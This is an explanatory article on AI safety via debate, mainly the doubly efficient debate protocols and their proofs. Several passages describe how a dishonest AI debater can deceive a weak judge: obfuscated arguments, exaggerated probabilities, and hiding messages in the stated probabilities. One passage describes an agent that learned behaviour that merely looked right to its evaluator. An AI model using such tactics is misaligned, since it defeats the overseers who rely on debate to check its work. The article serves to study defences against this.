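# Doubly efficient debate: bounding the honest debater's computation

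## Debate before a judge who cannot check everything

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions, and a judge with far less time or ability than either decides which one has won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced doubly efficient debate, a family of debate rules that limits both the honest debater's computation and the human labour required of the judge.

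Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with an AI system that drafts laws or contracts. Suppose such a system drafts a 1,000-page supply contract with 10,000 clauses for a company. A lawyer can take any single clause, look up the definitions it relies on, and judge whether it does what the company wanted. The company needs every clause to pass, because one bad clause can be expensive. Pinsent Masons' *the case of the million dollar comma* describes a dispute between the Canadian firms Rogers and Aliant that depended on a comma in a termination clause. The commission that heard the case thought the clause perfectly clear and sided with Aliant. Rogers then spent two months finding a French version of the contract, which was punctuated differently.

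Checking every clause costs too much, though. Lawyers at large US firms typically bill $500 to $900 an hour, according to *CUAD* (2021), a collection of more than 500 contracts annotated by legal experts for machine-learning research. The experts took an estimated 5 to 10 minutes for each reading of a page. At that pace and $500 an hour, reading the 1,000-page contract once takes 83 to 167 hours and costs about $42,000 to $83,000. The company might pay that once, for a contract it means to sign. A developer training the drafting system would have to pay it for every practice contract, and would get only a single good or bad mark each time.

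That mark matters because developers train such systems on people's ratings, adjusting the model to produce more of what people rated highly. If the raters cannot check the work, training rewards whatever looks good to them. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, compare this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. They also describe an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the two-dimensional clip shown to the human evaluator. In the same way, lawyers who skim practice contracts would train a system to write contracts that look good when skimmed.

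### How a debate produces a training signal

In a debate, debater A defends a claim and debater B disputes it. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. In the contract case, A is the system that drafted the contract, and it claims that all 10,000 clauses are acceptable. B responds by naming a single clause, say clause 7,214, which lets the supplier raise prices without notice. The judge sends that one clause to a lawyer. B wins if the lawyer rejects it, and A wins otherwise.

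The judge needs to read only one clause per contract because of the players' incentives. B has no reason to name a sound clause, since that loses the game, and A has no reason to submit a contract with a bad clause if B will find it. Over many practice contracts, the wins and losses push A to draft sound contracts and B to find faults accurately.

The argument depends heavily on B, because if B overlooks the bad clause, the lawyer never sees it and A is rewarded for a faulty contract. Irving and colleagues state the general condition as the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds as an empirical question for each setting. It can fail, most notably with obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate.

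Many debates need more than one exchange. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. A proposes Alaska and B proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. A objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and B replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may change their mind at every turn, and the debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change it back. The full case for a destination is a tree of all the points and counterpoints, which is too large for anyone to read, and the debate follows a single path down it. When both debaters pick their best statement at each turn, the result of that path is evidence about the whole tree. A novice at the board game Go can use a game between two strong players in the same way, by counting the score at the end without being able to evaluate the moves.

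Developers can have one model debate itself, which keeps the two sides evenly matched. After training, Irving and colleagues would take the model's answer without running the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run it, with no people involved, and would trust A's output as long as B does not point out a flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate directly as a source of training labels, whereas earlier experiments had mainly treated it as a way to assist people or to recover correct answers. It examines whether a debate helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers better than the judge could from the answers alone.

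### Machines, oracles and guarantees

Proving theorems about debate requires an exact statement of what the debaters disagree about. In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, they disagree about the output of an agreed procedure, the machine M. For the contract, M checks in order whether each clause is acceptable, writes down each answer, and outputs "yes" if every answer was yes. Formally, M is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which does one very simple thing at each step. In practice, it would be a set of instructions in ordinary language.

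The transcript is the step-by-step record of a run of M. Its length, T, is the number of steps, and its last entry is M's output. Each entry depends on only a small part of the record. An entry that records a lawyer's answer depends only on the text of the clause, so the judge can check that entry without redoing the rest of the run.

Whether a clause is acceptable is a matter of human judgement that nobody can write into M as a formula. M therefore consults a human-judgement oracle, a black box that answers questions as a human would. Each question is one oracle query. The debaters and the judge can query the oracle too. When the judge makes a query, a lawyer has to read the clause and be paid for it. When a debater makes one, it predicts the lawyer's answer from its training. A can therefore run M on all 10,000 clauses using its predictions, while the developer pays a lawyer to read only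 one. The scheme assumes that these predictions are accurate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the systems' ability.

Computer scientists measure effort against the size of the input, n. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and in exponential time if the number grows like 2ⁿ. Here n is the number of clauses, 10,000. Examining each clause once takes 10,000 questions. Checking every pair of clauses for contradictions takes about 50 million, which is too many for lawyers but manageable for a computer. Examining every possible combination of clauses takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 3,000 digits, which no computer will ever get through. Computer scientists therefore usually treat polynomial time as feasible and exponential time as infeasible. The rule is rough, because n⁵⁰ is also polynomial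 but is infeasible even for modest n.

A debate can fail by rejecting a true claim or accepting a false one. Completeness limits the first kind of failure. It means that when the claim is true and A is honest, the judge accepts it with probability at least c, whatever B does. Soundness limits the second kind. It means that when the claim is false and B is honest, the judge accepts it with probability at most s, whatever A does. The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it. If lawyers always gave the same answer about the same clause, the contract debate would reach c = 1 and s = 0.

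"Honest" here means only that a debater follows a strategy the rules specify in advance, such as running M and pointing to an entry that A got wrong. Both guarantees require at least one debater to be honest in this sense. They do not cover debates in which both sides play badly, as one would expect early in training.

### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time procedure, H, and asked which questions a debate before H can decide. Their answer uses two classes of questions from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A completed Sudoku grid, for example, is quick to check however long it took to fill in. PSPACE, which includes all of NP, contains the questions that a computer can settle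 with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time. Nobody has published a fast general method for NP questions, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The matter was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported on it in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

With no debaters, H decides only what it can work out alone. If A may make one statement, H can decide any question in NP, because A can supply the proof. If B may then reply, H can also decide whether A has some statement that survives every possible reply. Further rounds give longer alternations of the same kind:

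∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here q is the question, "∃x₀" means "there is a statement x₀ such that", and "∀x₁" means "for every statement x₁". A chooses the statements marked ∃ and B chooses those marked ∀, so A can force a win exactly when the formula is true. The proof then uses the standard result that every question in PSPACE has an equivalent formula of this form with a polynomial number of turns. So for every question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. Debates of this kind can't decide questions outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can search the tree of possible debates one branch at a time.

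An example from the same paper, counting prime numbers, shows how such a weak judge can decide a debate. Suppose A claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024. The true number is 172, with 97 in the lower half of the range and 75 in the upper half. A must say how many of the 173 are in each half, and at least one of those counts must be false. B picks a half with a false count, A splits that count in the same way, and after ten halvings a single number remains. The judge only needs to check that the sums add up and test whether the last number is prime. For numbers of up to n binary digits, the debate takes n halvings, although the range holds 2ⁿ numbers.

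B has much more to do, because it needs the true count for each half at every stage to know which half is false. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes roughly 2 to the power of n/2 steps, so with 200 binary digits an honest B needs about 10³⁰ steps to expose one false figure. An honest A defending a true count has the same problem. The theorem avoids it by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, including enough for the honest debater to carry out computations of exponential length.

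Irving and colleagues offered their complexity arguments only as analogies, and did not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) consider it unlikely that even a superhuman AI could solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE. They add that a winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it. This objection applies to any theorem about what optimal debaters could do, even if those debaters need little computation.

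The 2018 theorem is also little help to the company with the contract. It allows a polynomial-time judge to ask people a polynomial number of questions, which easily permits 10,000 questions about 10,000 clauses. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have since shown that for essentially the same class of problems, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. However, their result still assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

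In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied debate on questions that a polynomial-time machine M can settle by consulting human judgement. They proved that when this judgement is consistent, there are debate rules under which the honest debater needs only polynomial-time computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge has to ask people does not grow with the length of M's transcript. They also proved that when human answers are noisy, the honest debater still wins more often than not, with the number of questions still independent of the transcript's length, provided that small changes in the probabilities of those answers only slightly change the probability of M's verdict.

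## Why the honest debater's computing cost must be bounded

Training a debater adjusts the parameters of a model that can do only a limited amount of computation before each statement. Honest play in the prime-counting debate takes about 10³⁰ steps for numbers of 200 binary digits, and no setting of the parameters lets the model carry out that many. Training therefore can't produce honest play, however well the rules would reward it. It can only favour the most successful strategy that the model can carry out, which may be dishonest.

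Irving and colleagues accepted in 2018 that no practical system would play optimally. They hoped that debaters close to optimal play would still try to be honest, even if they missed some arguments, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument". A more specific hope was that a trained model might compactly represent a problem that would take exponentially many steps to explain fully in human terms. It might then use that representation to go straight to the faulty step in an opponent's argument, but debates between people gave reason to doubt this.

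### Obfuscated arguments

In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran debates at OpenAI to find rules that favour the honest side. Two people who understood a physics puzzle argued for different answers before a judge who did not understand it. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. Under their rules, the debaters broke each argument into smaller claims, picked one to dispute, and repeated this until only a narrow claim remained for the judge to settle.

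The problem first appeared in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. Barnes was confident that without friction the water must travel equally far from both pipes, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, and argued that higher pressure in one pipe would send its water further. Arguing the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake. Under rules that settle a debate on one disputed claim, a debater who knows there is a mistake but cannot locate it gets no credit.

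A year later, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often create this situation on purpose. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument contains a few flawed steps among so many sound ones that a search is unlikely to find a flaw, and neither debater knows where the flaws are.

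They also describe how to build one. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that sounds relevant and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the debater's answer is wrong, then defends it with another claim of the same kind. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false premises that the wrong answer is easy to support.

Factoring large numbers is one example. Suppose N is a number of 2,048 binary digits, the product of two large secret primes, like the numbers used in RSA encryption, and A falsely claims that N is prime. Both debaters know the claim is false because they can run a fast primality test, which shows that N has factors but not what they are. Finding the factors is much harder. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use the same example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* and note that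 no polynomial-time algorithm for factoring is known.

A argues that N has no factors because there are none below 2¹⁰²⁴, where the smaller one would have to be. A cuts this range in half and asserts that neither half contains a factor. One of the two assertions is false, and B must choose which to dispute. A then halves the disputed range and makes the same assertions about its two parts. After 1,024 halvings, a single number remains, and the judge divides N by it. B wins if the number divides N exactly; otherwise A wins.

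A only has to compute midpoints, but to win, B must pick the half containing the factor every time. Each correct choice reveals one binary digit of the factor, so B could reliably choose correctly only if it could factor N. If B guesses, its chance of winning is roughly one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

B can argue that a primality test shows N is composite, and give a proof that the test is reliable. But A can then claim that this proof contains a mistake A can't locate, just as B does about the intervals. The judge now has two long arguments, each with an alleged mistake that nobody can point to. Spot checks hardly help, because every step of B's proof is correct and so is almost every assertion in A's argument.

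Barnes and Christiano doubt that this lie would defeat a debate. B might persuade the judge that errors in a proof are much easier to find than prime factors, so A's failure to find an error is evidence that there is none. In the physics debates they saw no comparable way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones, since honest arguments were also long and depended on many claims all being true. Two honest arguments they mapped out had about 30 claims each with less than half of the structure filled in. On the narrowest claims, the two sides never differed by more than about 100% versus 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

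They also give a version in formal logic that works for any false claim F. A picks a statement P that seems equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both "P" and "if P, then F". If P is true, only the second assertion is false, and if P is false, only the first is. A can split each assertion again using a new uncertain statement, and exactly one of the resulting assertions will be false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions. If B disputes one at random, A wins 1,023 times out of 1,024 even though F is false.

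The judge can't fix this by adopting a stricter rule. A judge who accepts any argument in which nobody finds a flaw will accept obfuscated ones. But if the judge instead rejects any long argument that an opponent calls flawed, the judge will throw out many true conclusions, and the dishonest debater can win just by alleging flaws.

Even the prime-counting debate can fail when the debaters' computation is limited. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly over short ranges but only estimate over long ones. Suppose A overstates the total by 8 and spreads the excess across the two halves so that both counts look plausible. B can't tell which half is worse and picks one at random, which on average halves the excess in the range still being debated. After three halvings, A's count for the remaining range is too high by about 1, and after a few more it is probably correct. The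 debate then ends on a short range that A has counted correctly, so A wins.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computation, a debate can essentially establish only what that debater could have verified on its own. For polynomial-time debaters, they identify this with the class MA, which contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a randomised polynomial-time procedure can check with a small chance of error. MA is believed to be far smaller than PSPACE.

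They thought this was a serious loss in practice too. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't write out, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. Their confidence may come from concepts and instincts built up over many cases, and these may not help them find the flaw in an argument built from a layperson's concepts. A model that has learned from vast amounts of data could be in the same position.

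### Three bounds on the honest debater's cost

Guarantees about debate differ in how much computation they allow the honest side. The 2018 theorem allows an unlimited amount, so the winning strategy it guarantees may be one that no real debater can follow. In the factoring debate, for example, an honest B with unlimited computation factors N and wins.

A guarantee better suited to training would let the honest debater win using about as much computation as its opponent. In self-play the same model argues both sides, so neither side can use much more computation than the other. Recursive rules can fail to provide this guarantee. In the factoring debate, for example, A computes a midpoint each round while B has to factor N. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2026 paper on obfuscation, provides the guarantee for arguments that are not too sensitive to any of their parts.

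A guarantee that the honest debater needs computation comparable to its opponent's has its own weaknesses. The honest debater's budget has to rise with the dishonest one's, so a liar with far more computing power may still win. In prover-estimator debate, for every dishonest A there is some honest B that keeps A's average reward low, but a different A may require a different B. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) say this is much weaker than having a single honest strategy that works against every opponent, and that training for the single strategy is much more stable and tractable.

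Doubly efficient debate instead limits the honest debater to a fixed polynomial amount of computation, however much its opponent uses. Irving and colleagues had warned that a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent could not refute. Because the fixed amount is enough against any opponent, extra strength does not help a dishonest debater. When human judgement is consistent, the honest debater needs at most a logarithmic factor more computation than the original task, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the 2023 paper and its possible extensions.

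In return, A can no longer argue however it likes. Suppose the agreed procedure M in the factoring debate is a polynomial-time primality test. A has to write out a complete run of M on N that ends in "prime". Since N is not prime, a correct run would end differently, so A's record must contain an error. B runs the same test, compares the two records, and names the first entry where they differ. B never has to look for a factor.

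The contract debate is safe from obfuscation for the same reason. The argument the two debaters produce together is too long for the judge to check but short enough for B. B can go through all 10,000 clauses using its own predictions of what a lawyer would say, and will find the bad one if those predictions are accurate.

A polynomial bound can still allow a lot of computation. Because the bound depends on the size of the question, the honest debater may have to run M from beginning to end while a liar does almost no work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that answers a question quickly using learned shortcuts, where an argument that people could check would be as long as the model's entire training data. The theorem would still apply, but the argument would be too long for any debater to write out. A guarantee that the honest debater needs only about as much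 computation as the liar would therefore be valuable even where a polynomial bound already exists.

### The definition of a debate protocol

The formal definition in the 2023 paper is for yes-or-no questions. Let x be an input of length n, and let L be the set of inputs for which the correct answer is "yes". In the contract case, x is a contract and L contains every contract whose clauses are all acceptable.

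A (P_time, V_time, q)-debate protocol consists of three oracle Turing machines, meaning Turing machines that can query the human-judgement oracle. They are the honest debaters A and B and the judge V. The debaters exchange messages for a set number of rounds, with each message depending on x and on the messages already sent. V then outputs 1 to accept the claim that x is in L, or 0 to reject it. The three quantities in the name are limits on cost:

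- P_time is the time in which A and B run, counting each of their oracle queries as one step.
- V_time is the time in which V runs.
- q is the number of oracle queries that V makes.

Choose two numbers c and s with 1 ≥ c > ½ > s ≥ 0. The protocol decides L with completeness c and soundness s if both of these conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** if x ∈ L, then for every oracle Turing machine B′, however long it runs, the debate between A and B′ satisfies Pr[V outputs 1] ≥ c.
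- **Soundness:** if x ∉ L, then for every oracle Turing machine A′, however long it runs, the debate between A′ and B satisfies Pr[V outputs 1] ≤ s.

The time limit P_time applies to the honest strategies A and B but not to A′ or B′. A and B are also part of the protocol, so they are fixed before anyone chooses an opponent, and the same A has to succeed against every B′.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate doubly efficient when P_time is polynomial in n and the judge does much less work. V_time should grow linearly with the length of a single oracle query, and at most linearly with n. The number of queries q should grow more slowly than n, and ideally stay constant.

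The numbers c and s must lie on opposite sides of one half because a judge who tossed a coin would accept with probability one half whatever the truth. If the gap between them is fixed, the company can make errors as rare as it likes by running the debate enough times and taking the majority verdict. The judge makes another q queries in each repetition.

### Honesty in a zero-sum game

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also restate the definition in terms of game theory. For each input x, the judge's procedure defines a separate game. The first player chooses any oracle Turing machine to play A's part, and the second chooses any to play B's. The first player's payoff is the probability that V accepts, and the second player's is one minus that probability. The payoffs add up to one, so subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum.

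If the claim is true, an honest first player has an expected payoff of at least c, whatever the second player does. If it is false, an honest second player has an expected payoff of at least 1 − s. Both bounds are above one half, so the honest side always has the larger expected payoff. With c = 0.6, for example, an honest defender of a true claim wins at least 60% of the time.

This also limits what can happen at an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. When the claim is true, the first player can get at least c by switching to honest play, so any equilibrium must already give that player at least c. This means the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least c. By the same reasoning, the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most s.

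The argument works only if the players can choose the honest strategy. In doubly efficient debate, they can still choose it when both are limited to time P_time. In the factoring debate, an honest B limited to polynomial time has no known way to win. The best strategies available to the players may then include a successful lie, so training could work as intended and still produce a debater that lies.

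However, debaters at an equilibrium may reach the right verdict using strategies other than the honest ones in the protocol. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a version of the 2023 rules in which A states probabilities. It shows that A can alter these slightly without changing who wins, and thereby convey information about an unrelated matter to the judge. Even when each round reveals little, the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The payoffs reward winning, so they give A no reason to prefer one winning argument to another.

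Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy when a protocol has completeness and soundness of this kind. A dominant strategy, in the usual sense, does at least as well as any alternative against every opponent. Honest play meets this definition when c = 1 and s = 0, because the honest player always wins. When c is lower, the honest player is guaranteed only a minimum payoff, and another strategy may do better against a weak opponent. Suppose that M accepts a true claim with probability 0.7 because human opinion is divided, and that B never objects. An honest A then wins about 70% of the time, while an A that overstates its probabilities can win every time. Training may therefore reward exaggeration early on, when B is still poor at spotting errors.

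The definition leaves open whether training would ever get past that stage. The players in the formal game can choose any Turing machine, whereas training changes the parameters of a particular neural network in small steps. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle on optimal play, and they described one way it might not. Both debaters could learn to be honest and, with no more lies to expose, forget how to expose them. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier versions sometimes prevents such cycles.

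Barnes and colleagues also point out that the judge may favour a completely honest debater over a dishonest one without favouring a slightly dishonest debater over a very dishonest one. A model that starts out dishonest would then get no reward for small improvements, and might never reach the honest strategy. Learning theorists have begun to work on the general problem, and in 2023 Chen and others designed algorithms that learn an equilibrium of a debate game while keeping both the computation and the judge's effort manageable, even when the number of possible strategies is exponentially large. Experiments with trained language models also provide evidence about what debaters learn.

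## The protocols for consistent human judgement

Debate is easiest to analyse when people are consistent, so that the same question always gets the same answer. In the contract example, every lawyer who reads clause 7,214 rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this case as a warm-up and give two protocols for it. The honest debater always wins under both protocols, so c = 1 and s = 0.

When judgement is consistent, the human-judgement oracle is an ordinary function. M writes down an l-bit question and receives a 0 or a 1 one step later. The debaters can consult the same function, so A, B and the lawyers agree about every clause. Both proofs depend on this agreement. If lawyers rejected one borderline clause 30% of the time, B could challenge that clause and beat an honest A in 30% of debates, so noisy judgement needs a different protocol.

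The theorems give resource bounds in O notation. For example, O(T log T) means at most a fixed multiple of T log T. Logarithms are base 2, so log T is the number of times T can be halved before reaching 1. For a run of T = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps, log T is 20.

### Halving the run

In the prime-counting debate, A split a range of numbers in half and B chose a half with a false count. The first protocol splits a run of M in the same way. It uses configurations, each of which records the full contents of M's memory, the position M is reading, and M's internal state at one moment. Anyone who has one configuration can work out the next, with the oracle's help if M is making a query. S is the number of bits in a configuration.

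The input x fixes the starting configuration. A states the final one, which has to show the output "yes", and thereby claims that M gets from the start to this end in T steps. Each round then goes as follows:

1. A states the configuration that M supposedly reached halfway through the disputed range.
2. B says which half of the range is false.
3. The debate continues on that half. If B chose the first half, A's halfway configuration becomes the new end. If B chose the second half, it becomes the new start.

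After log T rounds, one step is left. The judge checks that all the configurations are well formed and then carries out this step. If the step is a question to the oracle, the judge asks a person for the answer. A wins if the result matches the configuration A gave, and otherwise B wins.

Suppose M spends 100 steps on each of the contract's 10,000 clauses, where copying a whole phrase counts as one step. It uses the remaining 48,576 steps to combine the answers and then waits. At step 721,400 it records the lawyer's answer about clause 7,214. The true answer is "no", but A pretends it was "yes" and continues the run from that answer. A's configurations are therefore all true before step 721,400 and all false from that step on.

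| Round | Disputed range | Halfway point | A's halfway configuration | Half B chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 | true | second |
| 2 | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | 786,432 | false | first |
| 3 | 524,288 to 786,432 | 655,360 | true | second |
| 4 | 655,360 to 786,432 | 720,896 | true | second |
| 5 | 720,896 to 786,432 | 753,664 | false | first |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 721,398 to 721,400 | 721,399 | true | second |

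After round 20, only step 721,400 remains in dispute. The judge sends clause 7,214 to a lawyer, who rejects it, and B wins. If A had instead admitted the "no" and then combined the 10,000 answers incorrectly, the last disputed step would have been mechanical, and the judge could have settled it without asking a lawyer.

The published rules contain a slip at the third point. B sends 1 if the first half is false and 0 if the second half is false, but the debate then continues with the second half after a 1 and the first half after a 0. In the example, B would correctly report in round 1 that the second half is false, but the debate would move to the first half, where everything A has said is true, so an honest B would lose. The version Brown-Cohen and colleagues published at a machine-learning conference in 2024 has the same slip. Swapping the two cases fixes it, and the theorem is unaffected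 because the proof already assumes that the debate moves to the half B called false.

The protocol is complete because, if the claim is true, an honest A can run M and state the true configuration each time. Whichever halves B chooses, both ends of the disputed range are configurations that M reached. The last remaining step is therefore a correct step of M, and the judge accepts.

For soundness, suppose the claim is false and B is honest. A's statement about the whole run is then false, because M does not end with "yes" when it starts from x. Whenever A's statement about a range is false, A's statement about at least one half must also be false, since the statement about the range would be true if both halves were. B can find a false half by running M from the start of the range to the middle. The first half is false if the result differs from A's halfway configuration, and otherwise the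 second half is.

So the disputed range always contains a false statement, and the judge finds it once the range is down to one step. No halfway configuration would make both halves true, so extra computing power does not help A. Unlike in the factoring debate, B can feasibly tell which half is false, because it only has to run M.

An honest A runs M once to get the final configuration, and can then find each halfway configuration by rerunning M from the start of the disputed range. These reruns take T/2 steps, then T/4, then T/8, and so on, for a total of fewer than T. An honest B's checks take the same number of steps, which is 1,048,575 for T = 2²⁰. Simulating one step takes up to about log T operations, because the simulator must track a reading position that may be 20 bits long here. Each honest debater therefore needs O(T log T) time, or a small multiple of 21 million operations in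 this example. Writing out or comparing the configurations adds O(S log T), which is no larger because the memory M uses, S, can't exceed its number of steps, T.

The judge reads about log T configurations of S bits each and simulates one step, which takes O(S log T) time and at most one query. This gives an (O(T log T), O(S log T), O(1))-debate protocol for any M that runs in time T and space S.

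How much computation the judge saves depends on how much memory M uses. If M uses almost as much memory as it takes steps, S is close to T, and the judge's computer does about as much work as it would running M. In the contract example, each configuration contains the contract itself, so the judge has to go through about 20 copies of it. Software can do that, and the company still pays for only one lawyer's answer, but the amount of computation is no longer small.

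Long before AI debate, complexity theorists used the halving idea to prove results about PSPACE, where M may run for 2ⁿ steps in a small memory. In that setting, the judge reads only about n configurations, but the honest debaters have to carry out 2ⁿ steps, as in the 2018 theorem. When T is polynomial, the same rules make honest play feasible. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) uses a similar search for the first disputed step, following work by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum on computations outsourced to several cloud servers.

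### Pointing to one entry of the transcript

The second protocol replaces the 20 rounds with a single exchange:

1. A writes out the whole transcript of M's run on x, all T entries of it.
2. B names one entry that it says is wrong, and lists the entries that M had to read to produce it.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks whether the named entry follows from them. If the entry records an answer from the oracle, the judge asks a person the same question.

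A wins if the entry is correct, and otherwise B wins. In the contract debate, A submits a transcript of 1,048,576 entries, B names entry 721,400, and the judge sends clause 7,214 to a lawyer.

The judge also has to check that the last entry is "yes", a check the published rules omit. Without it, A could defend a false claim by submitting the true transcript, which ends in "no", and B would have no wrong entry to name.

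B must not be able to cheat with its list either. If B listed the wrong entries and the judge believed it, a correct entry could look false and an honest A would lose. The published proof assumes that the judge reads the right entries. The judge can work out the list for itself if M's reading position at each step depends only on the step number and the length of the input. Any Turing machine can be converted to this form, but its run becomes longer by a factor of about log T.

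With these checks, completeness is immediate. An honest A submits the true transcript, in which every entry follows from the entries that M read to produce it, so A wins whichever entry B names.

For soundness, suppose that M's true output is "no". A's transcript must end in "yes", so it differs from the true transcript somewhere. An honest B runs M and names the first entry where the two differ. All earlier entries are correct, including the ones M read at that step, so carrying out the step on them gives the true entry. A wrote something else, so the judge's check fails and B wins.

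B must name the first difference. Once A has falsely recorded that clause 7,214 is acceptable, its final "yes" follows correctly from the recorded answers. If B named the final entry instead, the judge would find nothing wrong with it and A would win, even though the entry is false.

The 20 bits that B sends to locate the entry carry the same information as its 20 choices in the halving debate. Writing 0 each time B chose the first half and 1 each time it chose the second gives 10110000000111110111, which is binary for 721,399, the number of steps before the false one. In the halving debate B reveals this number one digit at a time and A states only what each choice calls for, whereas in the transcript debate A has to commit to every step before B says anything.

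Each honest debater simulates M once, which again takes O(T log T) time. A also writes out T entries and B compares them, but neither step adds significantly to that time. The judge reads at most about l entries, since a single question to the oracle can be l bits long, and each entry has an address of log T bits. The judge therefore runs in O(l log T) time and asks a person at most one question. These bounds hold for any problem that M decides in time T.

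The table compares the protocols for T = 2²⁰, assuming 65,536-bit configurations and 1,024-bit questions. The last two rows leave out constant factors.

| | Halving debate | Transcript debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 20 | 1 |
| What A sends | 20 halfway configurations and a final one | 1,048,576 entries |
| What B sends to locate the error | 20 bits, one per round | one 20-bit pointer |
| Questions to people | at most 1 | at most 1 |
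| Honest debater's time | T log T ≈ 21 million | T log T ≈ 21 million |
| Judge's time | S log T ≈ 1.3 million | l log T ≈ 20,000 |

The judge's work in the transcript debate hardly grows with T. If the run were a thousand times longer, the pointer would need 30 bits instead of 20, and the judge would still ask at most one question. The debaters' work would grow about 1,500-fold, because they have to carry out the whole run. Li and colleagues say doubly efficient debate works for a more limited class of problems than debate with unlimited debaters. The transcript debate is limited in this way because somebody has to be able to write out the entire run.

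### Cross-examination

Brown-Cohen and colleagues class the transcript protocol as a debate with cross-examination. They define this as a debate in which A, B and the judge may question separate copies of either debater that cannot communicate with each other, and the judge may read only selected parts of the debate.

Separate copies make it harder to shift the meaning of a claim. Suppose A says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. It claims that three lie between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. If B disputes the first claim, A lists 2, 3 and 5. If B disputes the second, A lists 5 and 7. Each answer looks fine by itself, because A counts 5 in whichever range B disputes. A separate copy of A, asked which range contains 5, doesn't know which claim B will dispute. Whichever range it names, B can dispute the claim about the other. If different copies give different answers,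 B can show the judge the contradiction.

A developer can easily copy a language model debater by running the same model several times, or by running it again with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its input. Nobody can reset a human debater this way. Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination in 2020. With computationally unlimited debaters, it extends the class of questions that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time.

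The transcript protocol uses only the selective reading, without questioning copies of A or B. To run it, a developer would need one A, one B and a file that A can't change after handing it over. Otherwise, A could wait for B to point to an entry and then correct it. Questioning copies becomes necessary when human answers are random, because the debaters then have to generate random numbers that neither side controls.

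The judge does little work because it reads only part of the transcript. A judge who had to read the whole transcript would need at least T steps, which is nearly as much work as running M. In the halving debate, the judge does read everything the debaters say, so its time depends on the size of M's memory.

### How few bits a judge can read

The transcript debate raises the question of how little a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict. *Debate is efficient with your time*, published by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in February 2026, studies this question for a function f that takes n input bits and returns 0 or 1. Two debaters who know the input take turns writing bits. The judge reads bits one at a time, from the input or the debate, and may choose each one based on those already read. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge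 can read under rules that let the honest debater always win.

Their main tool is the transcript debate, applied to a circuit instead of a Turing machine. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. If some circuit computes f, then

DQC(f) ≤ log(size) + 3.

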